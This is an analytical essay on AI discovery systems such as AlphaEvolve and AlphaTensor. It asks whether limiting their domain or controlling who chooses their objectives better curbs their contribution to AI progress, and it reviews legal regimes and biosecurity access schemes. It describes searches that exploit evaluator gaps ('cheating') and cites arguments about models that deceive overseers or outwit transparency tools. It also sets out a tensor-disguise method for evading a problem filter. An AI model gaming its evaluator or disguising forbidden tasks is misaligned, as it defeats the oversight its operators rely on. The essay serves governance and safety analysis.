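# Who chooses the problems: domain limits and control over objectives in AI discovery systems

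## What a restricted discovery system is and how it receives a problem

A restricted discovery system is an AI system that only looks for solutions in a technical domain, such as mathematics or algorithm design. It takes in a problem, searches for an answer better than the best one known, and returns that answer, usually as a computer program. The most prominent example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Some of the algorithms these systems find make AI itself cheaper to train and run, even though the systems seem safer than general-purpose AI agents. People who want to limit that contribution can either only restrict the system's domain or control who decides which problems it gets. Few authors have compared the two approaches directly, so the case for each is partly reconstructed from writing on related questions.

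*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system, reports two results that show why the choice between them is a real one. One task was to place 26 circles in a square of side one, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635. The other task was to speed up a kernel (a small, heavily used routine on an AI chip) that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel cuts each large multiplication into tiles, and its speed depends on a rule for choosing the tile sizes. AlphaEvolve found a rule that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

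The same search loop produced both results. The operator, which is the person or organisation that submits a problem, supplied a different starting program and a different evaluator, the program that scores each candidate solution. Written as functions of a candidate program *p*, the two scores are roughly these:

- circles: *h*(*p*) = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₂₆ if the packing is valid, and −∞ if any circles overlap or leave the square
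- kernel: *h*(*p*) = −(running time of the kernel on real chips when it uses tiling rule *p*)

The loop searches for solutions that increase *h* and has no other information about what *h* is for. For example, it has no information about whether a higher *h* would make language models cheaper to train, as a faster kernel would but a tighter packing of circles would not.

That price matters because it limits how much AI developers can do. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), explains the company's interest in efficiency by noting that developing generative models takes a great deal of computing. If a laboratory has a fixed budget and the cost of a training run falls by a fraction *f*, it can afford 1/(1 − *f*) times as many runs, or spend the difference on larger models and more experiments. For *f* = 0.01 that is only about 1% more, but the saving recurs on every run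 and compounds with others. Thirty independent savings of 1% would cut the bill by about a quarter.

### The search loop, step by step

The operator begins by describing the problem. In the version that Google sells to customers, the operator enters a title, a description of up to 5,000 characters and a programming language, and can add background documents, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. The language field accepts any value. The reference gives Python, CUDA (used to program Nvidia's graphics chips) and Verilog (used to describe circuits) as examples.

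The system next receives a seed program, a working solution from which the search starts. The search may rewrite only the code between two marker comments. The seed can be crude. In a Google tutorial on the circle problem, it puts one circle in the centre, eight in a ring around it, sixteen in an outer ring and the twenty-sixth in a corner.

Then the system generates variants. A component called the prompt sampler picks earlier programs from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt. A large language model responds with proposed edits, each specifying a passage of code to find and its replacement. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues used two Gemini models for this, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. The default model for customers has been Gemini 4 Argon since late October 2026.

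The evaluator runs each new program and returns one or more numbers. If a circle packing breaks the rules, the evaluator in the tutorial also returns a note on what went wrong, which is included in later prompts. Operators can order the tests by difficulty so that weak candidates drop out before they use much computing time.

The database stores every scored program and then selects parents for the next round. It favours high scorers but keeps some variety, because the current best program may not lead to better ones. The cycle then repeats. A customer's run covers 100 programs by default and 100,000 at most. Improvements can take many steps to accumulate, and one of the matrix multiplication searches in the white paper needed 15 successive mutations to reach its final program.

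Adapting this system to a new problem takes very little work. After the circles, the tutorial moves to the travelling salesman problem, which here means finding the shortest round trip through fifty cities. The operator swaps in a new seed and metric, raises the search budget, and restarts the loop.

Operators also contribute advice, which can improve the results considerably. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it always did much better when a subject expert used it. One problem asks for small Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in a finite geometry with *q*² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets smaller than *q*² by an amount of order *q* log *q*. The team then mentioned in the prompt that a reduction of order *q*^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how to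 get it. AlphaEvolve immediately found constructions with a reduction of that order, and eventually matched the known one. Whoever submits a problem therefore shapes the outcome through the objective, the seed and the hints.

### Why the objective needs a score

The loop depends on fast, automatic scoring. Language models often produce plausible code that is wrong, and a run may generate thousands of candidates, far too many for a person to grade. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described the suitable problems as "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". Circle packing is one such problem, because a computer can check a packing almost instantly but nobody has a quick way to find the best one.

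A score that changes in small steps works better than a pass or a fail because it shows which failed attempts are closer to a solution. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of arranging cylinders so that each touches all the others. They could have counted the touching pairs, but scoring the distances between the cylinders gave faster and better results because near misses received some credit.

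The search also exploits whatever the evaluator fails to check. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon", which arose partly because some evaluators tested conditions such as positivity only at selected points. In practice, then, the evaluator defines the objective. If the written description conflicted with it, the description might influence the language model's suggestions, but the evaluator would still determine which programs are kept.

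This requirement excludes many problems. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks needing manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope, and that they concentrated on mathematics, computer science and system optimisation because those fields usually allow automatic scoring. But the requirement does not exclude AI-relevant objectives, those whose solution would make AI systems cheaper or faster to build or run. A machine can measure running time, memory use, chip area and a model's error rate, and these tend to vary in small steps, which suits the search. The white paper illustrates the input format with an image classifier scored on its accuracy. Limiting the system to scoreable problems therefore still allows much of the work that someone worried about cheaper AI would want to stop.

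### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is the third in a line of DeepMind systems, and each of its predecessors accepted a narrower range of problems. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, presented AlphaTensor in October 2022. It relies on the fact that a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers, a tensor *T*, can represent the multiplication of two matrices of a given size. Anyone who can write this tensor as a sum of *R* simple pieces,

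*T* = Σ *u*⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ *v*⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ *w*⁽ʳ⁾, for *r* = 1, …, *R*,

has a method for multiplying the matrices with *R* multiplications of individual numbers. The team turned the search for such sums into a single-player game. Each move subtracts one piece from the tensor and costs one point, and the player tries to reach zero in as few moves as possible. DeepMind trained a neural network from scratch to play. For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, where the standard approach, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice over, needs 49.

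AlphaTensor accepted a problem as a tensor and a reward. The tensor had to represent a bilinear operation, one that is linear in each of its two inputs, which rules out nearly everything people might want from an AI system. The reward was much less restricted, and adding one term to it was enough to give AlphaTensor an objective relevant to AI. In a second experiment, the team changed the reward to *r*′ = *r* + λ*b*, where *b* is minus the running time of the finished algorithm on a chosen chip and λ sets how heavily speed counts, and left the game unchanged. AlphaTensor then found ways to multiply large matrices that ran faster than the Strassen method on an Nvidia V100 and a Google TPU v2, both common chips for machine learning. These algorithms had the same theoretical complexity as Strassen's, so the whole gain came from fitting the hardware.

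FunSearch followed in December 2023. Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the game-playing network with Codey, a language model that Google had fine-tuned on code, and replaced the tensor with an evaluator and an initial program, a design that AlphaEvolve inherited. The cap set problem asks for the largest set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. FunSearch found a set of 512 in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. With a different evaluator, it found better rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. According to the AlphaEvolve white paper, FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and its evaluator had to finish within about 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. These practical limits largely ruled out evaluators that time a kernel on AI chips or train a model to test its performance.

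AlphaEvolve removed most of those limits in May 2025. It can rewrite whole files in any programming language and optimise several scores at once, and its evaluators can run for hours on AI chips. It also improved on AlphaTensor's problem, matrix multiplication, by finding a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting in 56 years. It found this method by rewriting the code of a standard numerical optimiser rather than by learning to play the tensor game.

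### Three kinds of domain restriction

A domain restriction limits the subjects a system can work on. The history above includes two quite different ways of imposing one.

AlphaTensor is an example of a system restricted by its training. Its network takes tensors as input and outputs triples of vectors, so no input can make it draft a business plan or write a computer virus. Someone would have to build and train another system to widen its range.

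AlphaEvolve is restricted by its software, which places a general model inside a narrow loop. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes the model's creative edits to the quantity of code, optimisation literature and mathematics it absorbed in training. The loop carries programs and scores, so it restricts the form of a problem but not its subject. FunSearch uses the same sort of loop around a less general model, one specialised in code. Google DeepMind said at the launch that AlphaEvolve suits any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a machine can verify, and named drug discovery and materials science as possible applications.

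The customer version of AlphaEvolve also has uses beyond mathematics. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* gives circle packing as its beginner's example and fine-tuning a language model as its advanced one, and one of its sample requests is to make a model's code faster. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists the training architecture of a large AI model alongside microchips and delivery networks as typical things to optimise.

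The remaining option is restriction by contract, where the system could work on a problem but the terms of use forbid the operator to submit it. The owner, the organisation that holds and runs the system, could allow circle packing and prohibit kernel work through the same interface. Such a rule is easy to write and revise. It works only to the extent that the owner can tell forbidden problems from permitted ones and is willing to enforce the rule, and it does not bind the owner.

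Arguments about these systems often depend on the kind of restriction involved. The claim that restricting the domain is enough holds only if the restriction comes from training, or from software that limits the system just as tightly. The claim that the choice of problem matters most assumes restriction by software that lets the operator supply the evaluator, although AlphaTensor's extra reward term suggests that the claim also applies to some extent to restriction by training. Google's use of AlphaEvolve to reduce its own computing costs is an example of restriction by software. Access policies, which set who may submit problems and which problems they may submit, are restriction by contract, and the owner can enforce them by logging submissions. Confining a system to a single institution is compatible with any of the three, because it limits who can operate the system without changing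 which problems the system can work on.

### Owner, operator and the user of the result

In the kernel example, Google filled every role, since it owned AlphaEvolve, submitted the problem and used the faster kernel. Novikov and colleagues say that most of their mathematical discoveries concern open problems suggested by two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to formulate them. DeepMind's staff still ran the system, so the person who thinks of a problem need not be the one who submits it.

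The roles separate further when the owner sells access, as Google has done since July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the language models, the program database and the prompt sampler, which make up nearly all of the system. The customer, as operator, designs and builds the evaluator, the one component that expresses the objective in code, and can run it on their own machines.

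The person who uses a result may be neither of them. DeepMind published its matrix multiplication algorithms, and any AI developer is free to try them, whatever the reason for the original search. Controlling the choice of problems cannot restrict that developer. How much this matters depends on how often results found for other purposes reduce the cost of AI, and AlphaTensor provides a little evidence that such results transfer imperfectly. Fawzi and colleagues got their hardware gains by rewarding speed on a particular chip, and an algorithm tuned for one of their two chips did less well on the other. A deeper algorithmic advance might transfer better.

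## The argument that restricting the domain is enough

The view that a domain restriction is enough can be reconstructed roughly as follows.

- Premise 1: The system can produce only results within its domain.
- Premise 2: No result within that domain adds much to AI progress.
- Premise 3: Outsiders can verify the restriction, and it will last.
- Conclusion: The risk is limited, whoever uses the system.

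If restricting the domain is enough, the owner does not need to vet operators, read the problems they submit or guess at their motives. That would be a great advantage over any policy that depends on trusting people.

Premise 2 has to be about the total, though, because small savings compound. Defenders of the argument therefore have to claim that the results the system is likely to produce add little even when taken together.

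"The risk" can also mean either that a system might pursue aims of its own, against its operators' wishes, or that it might do exactly what they ask and its answers might speed up the development of more powerful AI. Most of the writing behind the argument concerns the first risk, and the argument is much stronger there.

### Systems with aims of their own

The idea is older than the systems discussed here. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, considered oracles, AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. They judged an oracle limited to one domain to be less of a risk, provided that people can verify the restriction. (They also made proposals about who should choose the questions, which support the rival view.)

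One argument that a narrow system is safer is that it may know nothing about people. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, advise caution about advanced AI that relies on human models, meaning learned models of what people want, approve of or do. Their example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city, with people inspecting the design before they build it. If the AI has no model of human judgement, a design that looks good probably is good. An AI with such a model may have found a design suited to winning approval, and the inspectors are then relying on the same judgement that the AI has learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

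They also worry about bugs. If a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the system minimised what it should maximise, the result would be much worse in a system built around human preferences than in one built to solve puzzles. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system hide what it is doing or manipulate the people in charge of it.

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a design based on this concern. The model, called "STEM AI", would be trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that its reasoning stays within those subjects. Such a model could be very good at technical problems and much worse at tricking people. Solving purely technical problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology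 might also bring huge economic gains.

Hubinger does not think the restriction makes the model safe by itself. In the limit, the best solvers of technical problems would probably have instrumental goals that put them at odds with people. Limiting the model to its own field might not prevent this, because the model could create others that do consider the outside world. Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to stop the model from doing any optimisation of its own or make sure that any such optimisation is "myopic", aiming at a fixed standard without regard to later consequences. He hopes that either would be easier in a model that knows nothing about humans.

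The argument fits AlphaTensor well. It learned from scratch on arrays of numbers, so it had no data from which to build a model of a person. Its answers are also easy to check, since anyone can multiply out the factors and see whether the products add up to the original tensor.

AlphaEvolve fits this argument much less well because it contains a general language model. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained on human-generated text and video far more likely to develop human models than one trained in an artificial virtual world. The evaluator restores some of the lost protection because it is a program, so a candidate cannot raise its score by sounding convincing. But it checks only what it was written to measure, and Georgiev and colleagues found that the search exploits gaps in evaluators even on pure mathematics. An undetected flaw in a circle packing does no harm outside mathematics,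 but one in a kernel goes into the software that trains the next model.

A more recent proposal tries to extend the safety of narrow systems to more capable ones. *Bounded AI might be viable*, which Mateusz wrote at Convergence Analysis in early 2025, defines bounded AI as a system that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints there. The system should be strong in the abilities its users need and too weak in others to become dangerous. Mateusz gives the existing example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot cause a catastrophe on its own.

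This proposal is about what the whole system can do, including any software around the model. That helps the case for AlphaEvolve, because the loop around its language model narrows what comes out. But Mateusz adds that limits imposed after training work only if the model is not capable enough to get around them. That condition becomes harder to meet as the general model inside the loop gets stronger.

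### Answers that speed up AI

Restricting the domain does little to prevent acceleration. It limits what the system knows and can produce, but people can still use its results outside the domain. A faster way to multiply matrices is a mathematical result, but it also reduces the computation needed to train neural networks, which is mostly matrix multiplication. Premise 1 can therefore be true while premise 2 is false. AlphaTensor is the clearest case, since it was the most tightly restricted of DeepMind's three systems and still produced faster algorithms for machine-learning chips.

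Hubinger noticed this problem in 2020. Whatever safety STEM AI has comes from not thinking about humans, which also prevents it from helping researchers align other AI systems with human wishes. Hubinger considers this a weakness that none of the other ten proposals shares. Technology developed with STEM AI could make advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be safe. As a partial remedy, Hubinger suggests using the model for applications that might help with alignment, such as emulating a whole brain on a computer, but is unsure whether this is possible or would help. This remedy would change which problems people give the model while keeping its domain the same.

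Bounded AI runs into the same difficulty. Mateusz asks how limited a system's effects are inside and outside its domain, and wants it to be effectively impossible for effects to spread from one to the other. AlphaFold does reasonably well on this test, because protein structures are useful mainly to biologists. A system that discovers algorithms does badly, because AI developers are among the main users of algorithms. Mateusz does not discuss such systems, but does consider an AI that writes software, and lists self-improvement among the abilities it must not have. AlphaEvolve comes close to self-improvement with human help, since it runs on Gemini models and has made them faster to train.

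There is also no obvious way to keep the useful part of algorithm design and drop the rest. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the capabilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. Algorithm design seems to be high-risk in this sense if faster AI progress counts as damage, because the skill that speeds up a matrix routine for a weather forecast would also speed up one for a language model.

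A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 only rules out results that add *much*, and that the 1% AlphaEvolve took off Gemini's training time is not much. This is a fair point about single results. Many mathematical records, such as the tighter circle packing, don't save any computing time, and AlphaTensor's algorithms lost some of their advantage when run on a different chip. But the reply only works if operators pick their problems without AI in mind. A laboratory that wants cheaper training will submit kernels instead of circle-packing problems, and it will keep submitting them. How much the system adds to AI progress then depends on who is using it, which the conclusion was supposed to rule out.

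### Verifying the restriction and keeping it in place

Premise 3 is easy to satisfy for a system like AlphaTensor. An inspector can confirm from the format of the inputs and outputs that the network handles only tensors.

STEM AI would be harder to verify, because its domain is defined by what the model thinks about. Inspectors would depend on transparency tools, and Hubinger, discussing another of the proposals, doubts that such tools would work on a model actively trying to deceive. With AlphaEvolve, an inspector would learn very little from the format. Customers supply their own programs and evaluators, so the inspector would have to work out what each one is for.

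In early 2025, Mateusz could point to limits in AI models that developers had not imposed. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, answered questions at PhD level but could not play noughts and crosses optimally. Mateusz did not know how long such gaps would last, and general models have improved enormously since, so it would be unwise to rely on the gaps. Developers would have to limit a model deliberately, for instance by leaving politics and society out of the training data of a model meant for drug research.

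The people in control would also have to resist the temptation to undo the limits. Mateusz discusses an older proposal called Tool AI, in which AI would only calculate and advise, and humans would act. Critics objected that a system that can act is often more useful, which gives the people in control a reason to bend the rules or to follow them in letter but not in spirit. Mateusz thinks bounded AI reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

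DeepMind's record suggests that the problem is real for discovery systems. It moved from AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve in under three years, and each system was more useful than the one before, partly because it took a wider range of problems. DeepMind broke no promise by doing this, but it shows that a restriction on today's system is weak evidence of what the same owner will run in three years.

### Removing the subfields that matter to AI

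An obvious fix is to narrow the domain further by excluding the subfields whose results make AI cheaper. The most likely candidates are matrix multiplication, scheduling (deciding which jobs run on which machines), compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a chip) and circuit design. The argument below is again a reconstruction, tested against the published systems.

A domain limit that excluded matrix multiplication would leave few problems for AlphaTensor, which works on bilinear operations. Matrix multiplication is the most important of these. The limit would probably also have to exclude convolution, another bilinear operation, because it is a standard part of neural networks that recognise images.

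Mathematicians would still find AlphaEvolve well worth having under the restriction, because cap sets, circle packings, Nikodym sets and most of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried are outside the excluded subfields. Google might be less satisfied, because the restriction would allow work on delivery networks but not on microchips or AI training architectures, all of which it advertises as uses for the system.

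The boundaries are also hard to draw, because one abstract problem can have many uses. A shipping company could use one of FunSearch's bin-packing rules to fill containers, and a data centre could use the same rule to assign computing jobs to machines. If the ban on scheduling covers bin packing, the shipping company loses the rule too, but if it doesn't, the data centre can still use the rule to schedule jobs.

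An operator could also disguise a forbidden problem. Suppose the owner of a system like AlphaTensor bans the tensor *T* that represents matrix multiplication. The operator chooses three invertible matrices *A*, *B* and *C*, and submits *T*′ = (*A* ⊗ *B* ⊗ *C*)*T* instead, whose entries can look quite different. The system searches as usual and returns a sum of *R* pieces:

*T*′ = Σ *u*⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ *v*⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ *w*⁽ʳ⁾, for *r* = 1, …, *R*.

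The operator then reverses the change in each piece:

*T* = Σ *A*⁻¹*u*⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ *B*⁻¹*v*⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ *C*⁻¹*w*⁽ʳ⁾.

This is a method for multiplying matrices with *R* multiplications, and a filter that checked only for *T* would have missed it. The disguise might make the search harder, but the operator can try it with almost no effort.

Even honest work on permitted problems can produce something useful for AI. AlphaEvolve found its method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices by improving a numerical optimiser, and training a neural network is numerical optimisation. In geometry, dense arrangements of spheres in many dimensions provide efficient ways to round long lists of numbers, and rounding a model's parameters more coarsely reduces the computing resources needed to run it. Anyone listing dangerous subfields would have to anticipate links like these.

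It may work better to restrict what the evaluator can measure. An owner could forbid evaluators that time code on AI chips or train a model to see how well it performs. This would have blocked the Gemini kernel and AlphaTensor's hardware experiment while leaving nearly all of pure mathematics alone. FunSearch's practical limits had much the same effect by accident. But the rule has gaps, because counting multiplications requires no AI chip and an operator could replace the chip with a formula that predicts running time. The rule would also stop people from speeding up much software unrelated to AI.

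The strictest version allows only problems on an approved list. Premise 2 might then be nearly true, since somebody would have checked each problem for its likely effect on AI. But safety would depend on whoever draws up the list and very little on the domain, which is more or less the rival position.

### How the law relies on narrowness

Legislators have also treated narrow systems as less worrying. The main rules for powerful AI in Europe and California apply to general models, so a narrow enough system falls outside them.

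The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up text of the EU AI Act as amended in July 2026. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. AlphaTensor clearly does not qualify. The Act also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, so a narrow model cannot pose a systemic risk in the legal sense, however much its results speed up AI.

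This is odd, because European rules do recognise acceleration as a danger. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes the capability to automate AI research and development among its sources of systemic risk. The same contribution to AI research could therefore count as a systemic risk if it came from a general model but not if it came from a narrow one.

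AlphaEvolve is in a different position because the Gemini model inside it is general. The duties attached to general-purpose models apply to Gemini, whatever Google uses it for. The search loop is an AI system built on that model, and the Act's other rules for AI systems depend mostly on how people use them. The Act bans some practices and sets requirements for high-risk uses, and looking for a faster kernel does not naturally fit either category.

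How the Act applies is less clear when a company uses a system only for itself. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying them for "own use in the Union". But it exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research activity before a system goes into service. Pistillo regards whether the Act covers internal use as an open question. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, lean towards the view that it does, and consider the exemption for scientific systems narrow.

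On that reading, a system that only looked for theorems would probably be exempt, but it would be hard to argue that science was the sole purpose of a system that also cut the cost of commercial training runs. If Google runs AlphaEvolve for its own purposes in Britain or the United States, that may not count as own use in the EU. The Act also covers foreign providers whose system's output is used in the EU, but it leaves unclear whether a kernel counts as such output when Europeans use the model it helped to train.

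California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law as enacted, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. AlphaTensor fails the first two conditions for a foundation model, so the law would impose no duties on its owner even if its training had far exceeded that threshold.

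A language model inside a search loop could well be a frontier model. The count of operations includes fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a developer cannot get below the threshold by turning a general model into a mathematics specialist. The definition's wording does leave the developer some room to argue that the specialist was no longer designed for generality of output.

If the model is covered and its developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped to make weapons of mass destruction, committed a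 cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. Making AI cheaper to train is not on the list, so as far as the text goes, a laboratory could spend the whole quarter using a discovery system on its training kernels without having to report it.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments made the summaries confidential and removed risk assessments for internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Kwon and Casper add that the law provides no independent way to verify what companies report. They consider internal use important because what a company does with its own systems today helps determine which products it can release later, and when. The same reasoning applies to a narrow system that makes training cheaper, but their analysis, like the laws it examines, is about frontier AI.

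Other American rules follow a similar pattern. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Kwon and Casper find that New York's law, like California's, explicitly covers internal use but does not define when use is "extensive" enough to count. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would have been enforceable only against systems released outside the company that developed them.

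Future changes to these laws may not extend them to narrow systems. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but its task is to ensure that the definition covers *foundation* models at the frontier. The state laws may also not survive in their present form. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws.

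## The argument that the choice of problem matters most

Legal exemptions for narrow systems apply regardless of what people ask those systems to do. On the rival view, the choice of task is what is most worth controlling. The following argument for that view is again a rough reconstruction.

- Premise 1: The domain contains both AI-relevant objectives and harmless ones.
- Premise 2: AI-relevant objectives add far more to AI progress than harmless ones do.
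- Premise 3: The operator decides which objectives the system works on.
- Premise 4: Somebody can govern that decision.
- Conclusion: Governing the choice of problems controls most of what the system adds to AI progress.

"Harmless" here means only that a solution would do little or nothing to make AI cheaper. Premise 1 is easy to accept for AlphaEvolve, which used the same search loop to pack circles and to speed up a training kernel. The premise is less clear for AlphaTensor, because so much of what it can do concerns matrix multiplication.

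Domain restrictions are still of some use under this conclusion, since a narrower domain leaves fewer problems to check. But the conclusion implies that a system with a fairly wide domain could be safe if careful people control it, and that a narrow one could add a lot to AI progress if whoever controls it wants that.

### A simple model

Suppose that operators run a system *N* times in a year. A share *s* of the runs have AI-relevant objectives, and each of these lowers the cost of AI by *v*₁ on average. Every other run lowers it by *v*₀ on average, through side effects. The total reduction is then

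*N*(*s*·*v*₁ + (1 − *s*)·*v*₀).

Nobody has measured *v*₁ or *v*₀, so these numbers are only illustrative. Let *N* = 100, *v*₁ = 0.05% and *v*₀ = 0.0005%. The average saving *v*₁ would be 0.05% if one AI-relevant run in twenty saved 1%, about as much as the Gemini kernel did, and the other nineteen saved nothing. Similarly, *v*₀ would be 0.0005% if one harmless run in 2,000 happened to save 1% and the rest saved nothing.

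With no AI-relevant runs at all, the year's total is 0.05%. With five it is about 0.30%, and with fifty about 2.5%.

A rule about problems could achieve most of the possible reduction in absolute terms without being perfect. Suppose that half of all runs would be AI-relevant without a rule, and that a rule stops nine out of ten of those, so that the operators submit harmless problems instead. The total falls from 2.5% to 0.30%, compared with 0.05% under a perfect rule. In relative terms, the remaining AI-relevant runs still make a large difference, since one in a hundred is enough to double the total from its minimum.

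All of this depends on the gap between *v*₁ and *v*₀. In the table, *N* stays at 100 and *v*₁ at 0.05%, while *v*₀ rises until it equals *v*₁.

| Share of AI-relevant runs | *v*₀ = 0.0005% | *v*₀ = 0.025% | *v*₀ = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.30% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 5% |

The choice of problem makes no difference in the last column, where only running the system less often would reduce the total.

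The number of runs matters in the first column too. The side effects of 10,000 harmless runs would add up to about 5%, as much as 100 runs aimed at AI. A system with thousands of customers could easily reach 10,000 runs. This total is probably too high, because later runs would often rediscover the same savings, but the argument is clearly more reliable for a system that a few people use sparingly than for one on general sale.

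The averages also hide differences between operators that a rule based only on the problem would not capture. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did much better when subject experts used it, so a team of kernel engineers would presumably have a higher *v*₁ than an amateur with the same objective.

### The drug-discovery experiment

The best-known case in which a change of objective made a useful system dangerous comes from chemistry. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how people might misuse AI in drug discovery. The company's researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, and said they had never considered that it might be misused.

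To prepare, Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the company's software, which normally penalised toxicity in the molecules it proposed, so that it rewarded toxicity instead. Within hours, the software had generated about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. Nobody made any of them, and the team published the episode as a warning.

The software designed molecules both before and after it was redirected, so a rule confining it to molecular design would have changed nothing. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, describes such methods as "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise". The review also notes that the team showed how easy it is to redirect the search but left open whether the molecules were as toxic as predicted. The argument about discovery systems depends only on the ease of redirection.

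The analogy is imperfect. A reviewer would immediately see a problem with a scoring rule that rewarded toxicity, but rewarding a short running time looks harmless because almost every programmer wants one, and a faster kernel benefits nearly everyone who uses it. The objection to rewarding it concerns the pace of AI as a whole. A toxic molecule also does no harm until someone manufactures it, whereas a kernel is ready to use when the search ends.

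The difference that causes more trouble for premise 4 is that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals owned the software and ran the experiment itself, so no rule about outside users would have stopped it. The team's recommendations included offering models through an interface that lets the developer control how they are used, better ethical training for students, and a hotline for reporting people who work on toxic molecules without a medical purpose. Of these, only the hotline would do much about an owner that misused its own system, and only if an insider reported the misuse.

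### The debate about biological design tools

Biologists have since had the most developed argument about whether anyone can govern what people ask of a specialised AI system, in this case models that predict or design proteins, genes and whole genomes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains why the usual chatbot safeguards work badly for these models. A chatbot can recognise a dangerous request and decline it, but a model that takes in one sequence and returns another has no information about what the user intends. It therefore cannot refuse, and safety depends mostly on controls outside the model. The same is true of AlphaTensor, which would factor any tensor it was given.

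Restricting what a biological model knows has provided incomplete protection. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later recovered a modest part of the missing ability by training it further. Chan and colleagues therefore consider control over access the most important layer of protection, but many developers have given up that control. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open, so access to them can no longer be restricted.

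The most detailed access scheme is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and sets stricter conditions for people who want the complete model than for those who use it through the developer's interface. At the highest risk level, an interface user must be identifiable, belong to a legitimate institution and have a reason to use the tool. Someone who wants the complete model must have a specific project that requires it, and the developer checks this against grant documents or with another person at the institution.

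The framework therefore provides for judging purposes as well as people, as premise 4 requires. But it does so for a project as a whole, and a project can involve a great many separate requests. For those, Carter and Butchello rely on the interface's host to watch for unusual patterns or requests outside a tool's normal use, and they admit that many such methods are underdeveloped.

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents a closer parallel to vetting objectives. Its program, released in August, reads a plan for editing a genome before anyone carries it out, then allows it, refuses it or flags it for human review. According to the paper, only recommendations had governed this stage of the work until then. The equivalent for a discovery system would read the seed program and the evaluator before the search began.

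Some organisations are adopting access rules for their own systems. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is for example building managed access into its AI platform for pandemic preparedness. It treats this as a foundation for other layers, which may include an AI agent that monitors the system for risks.

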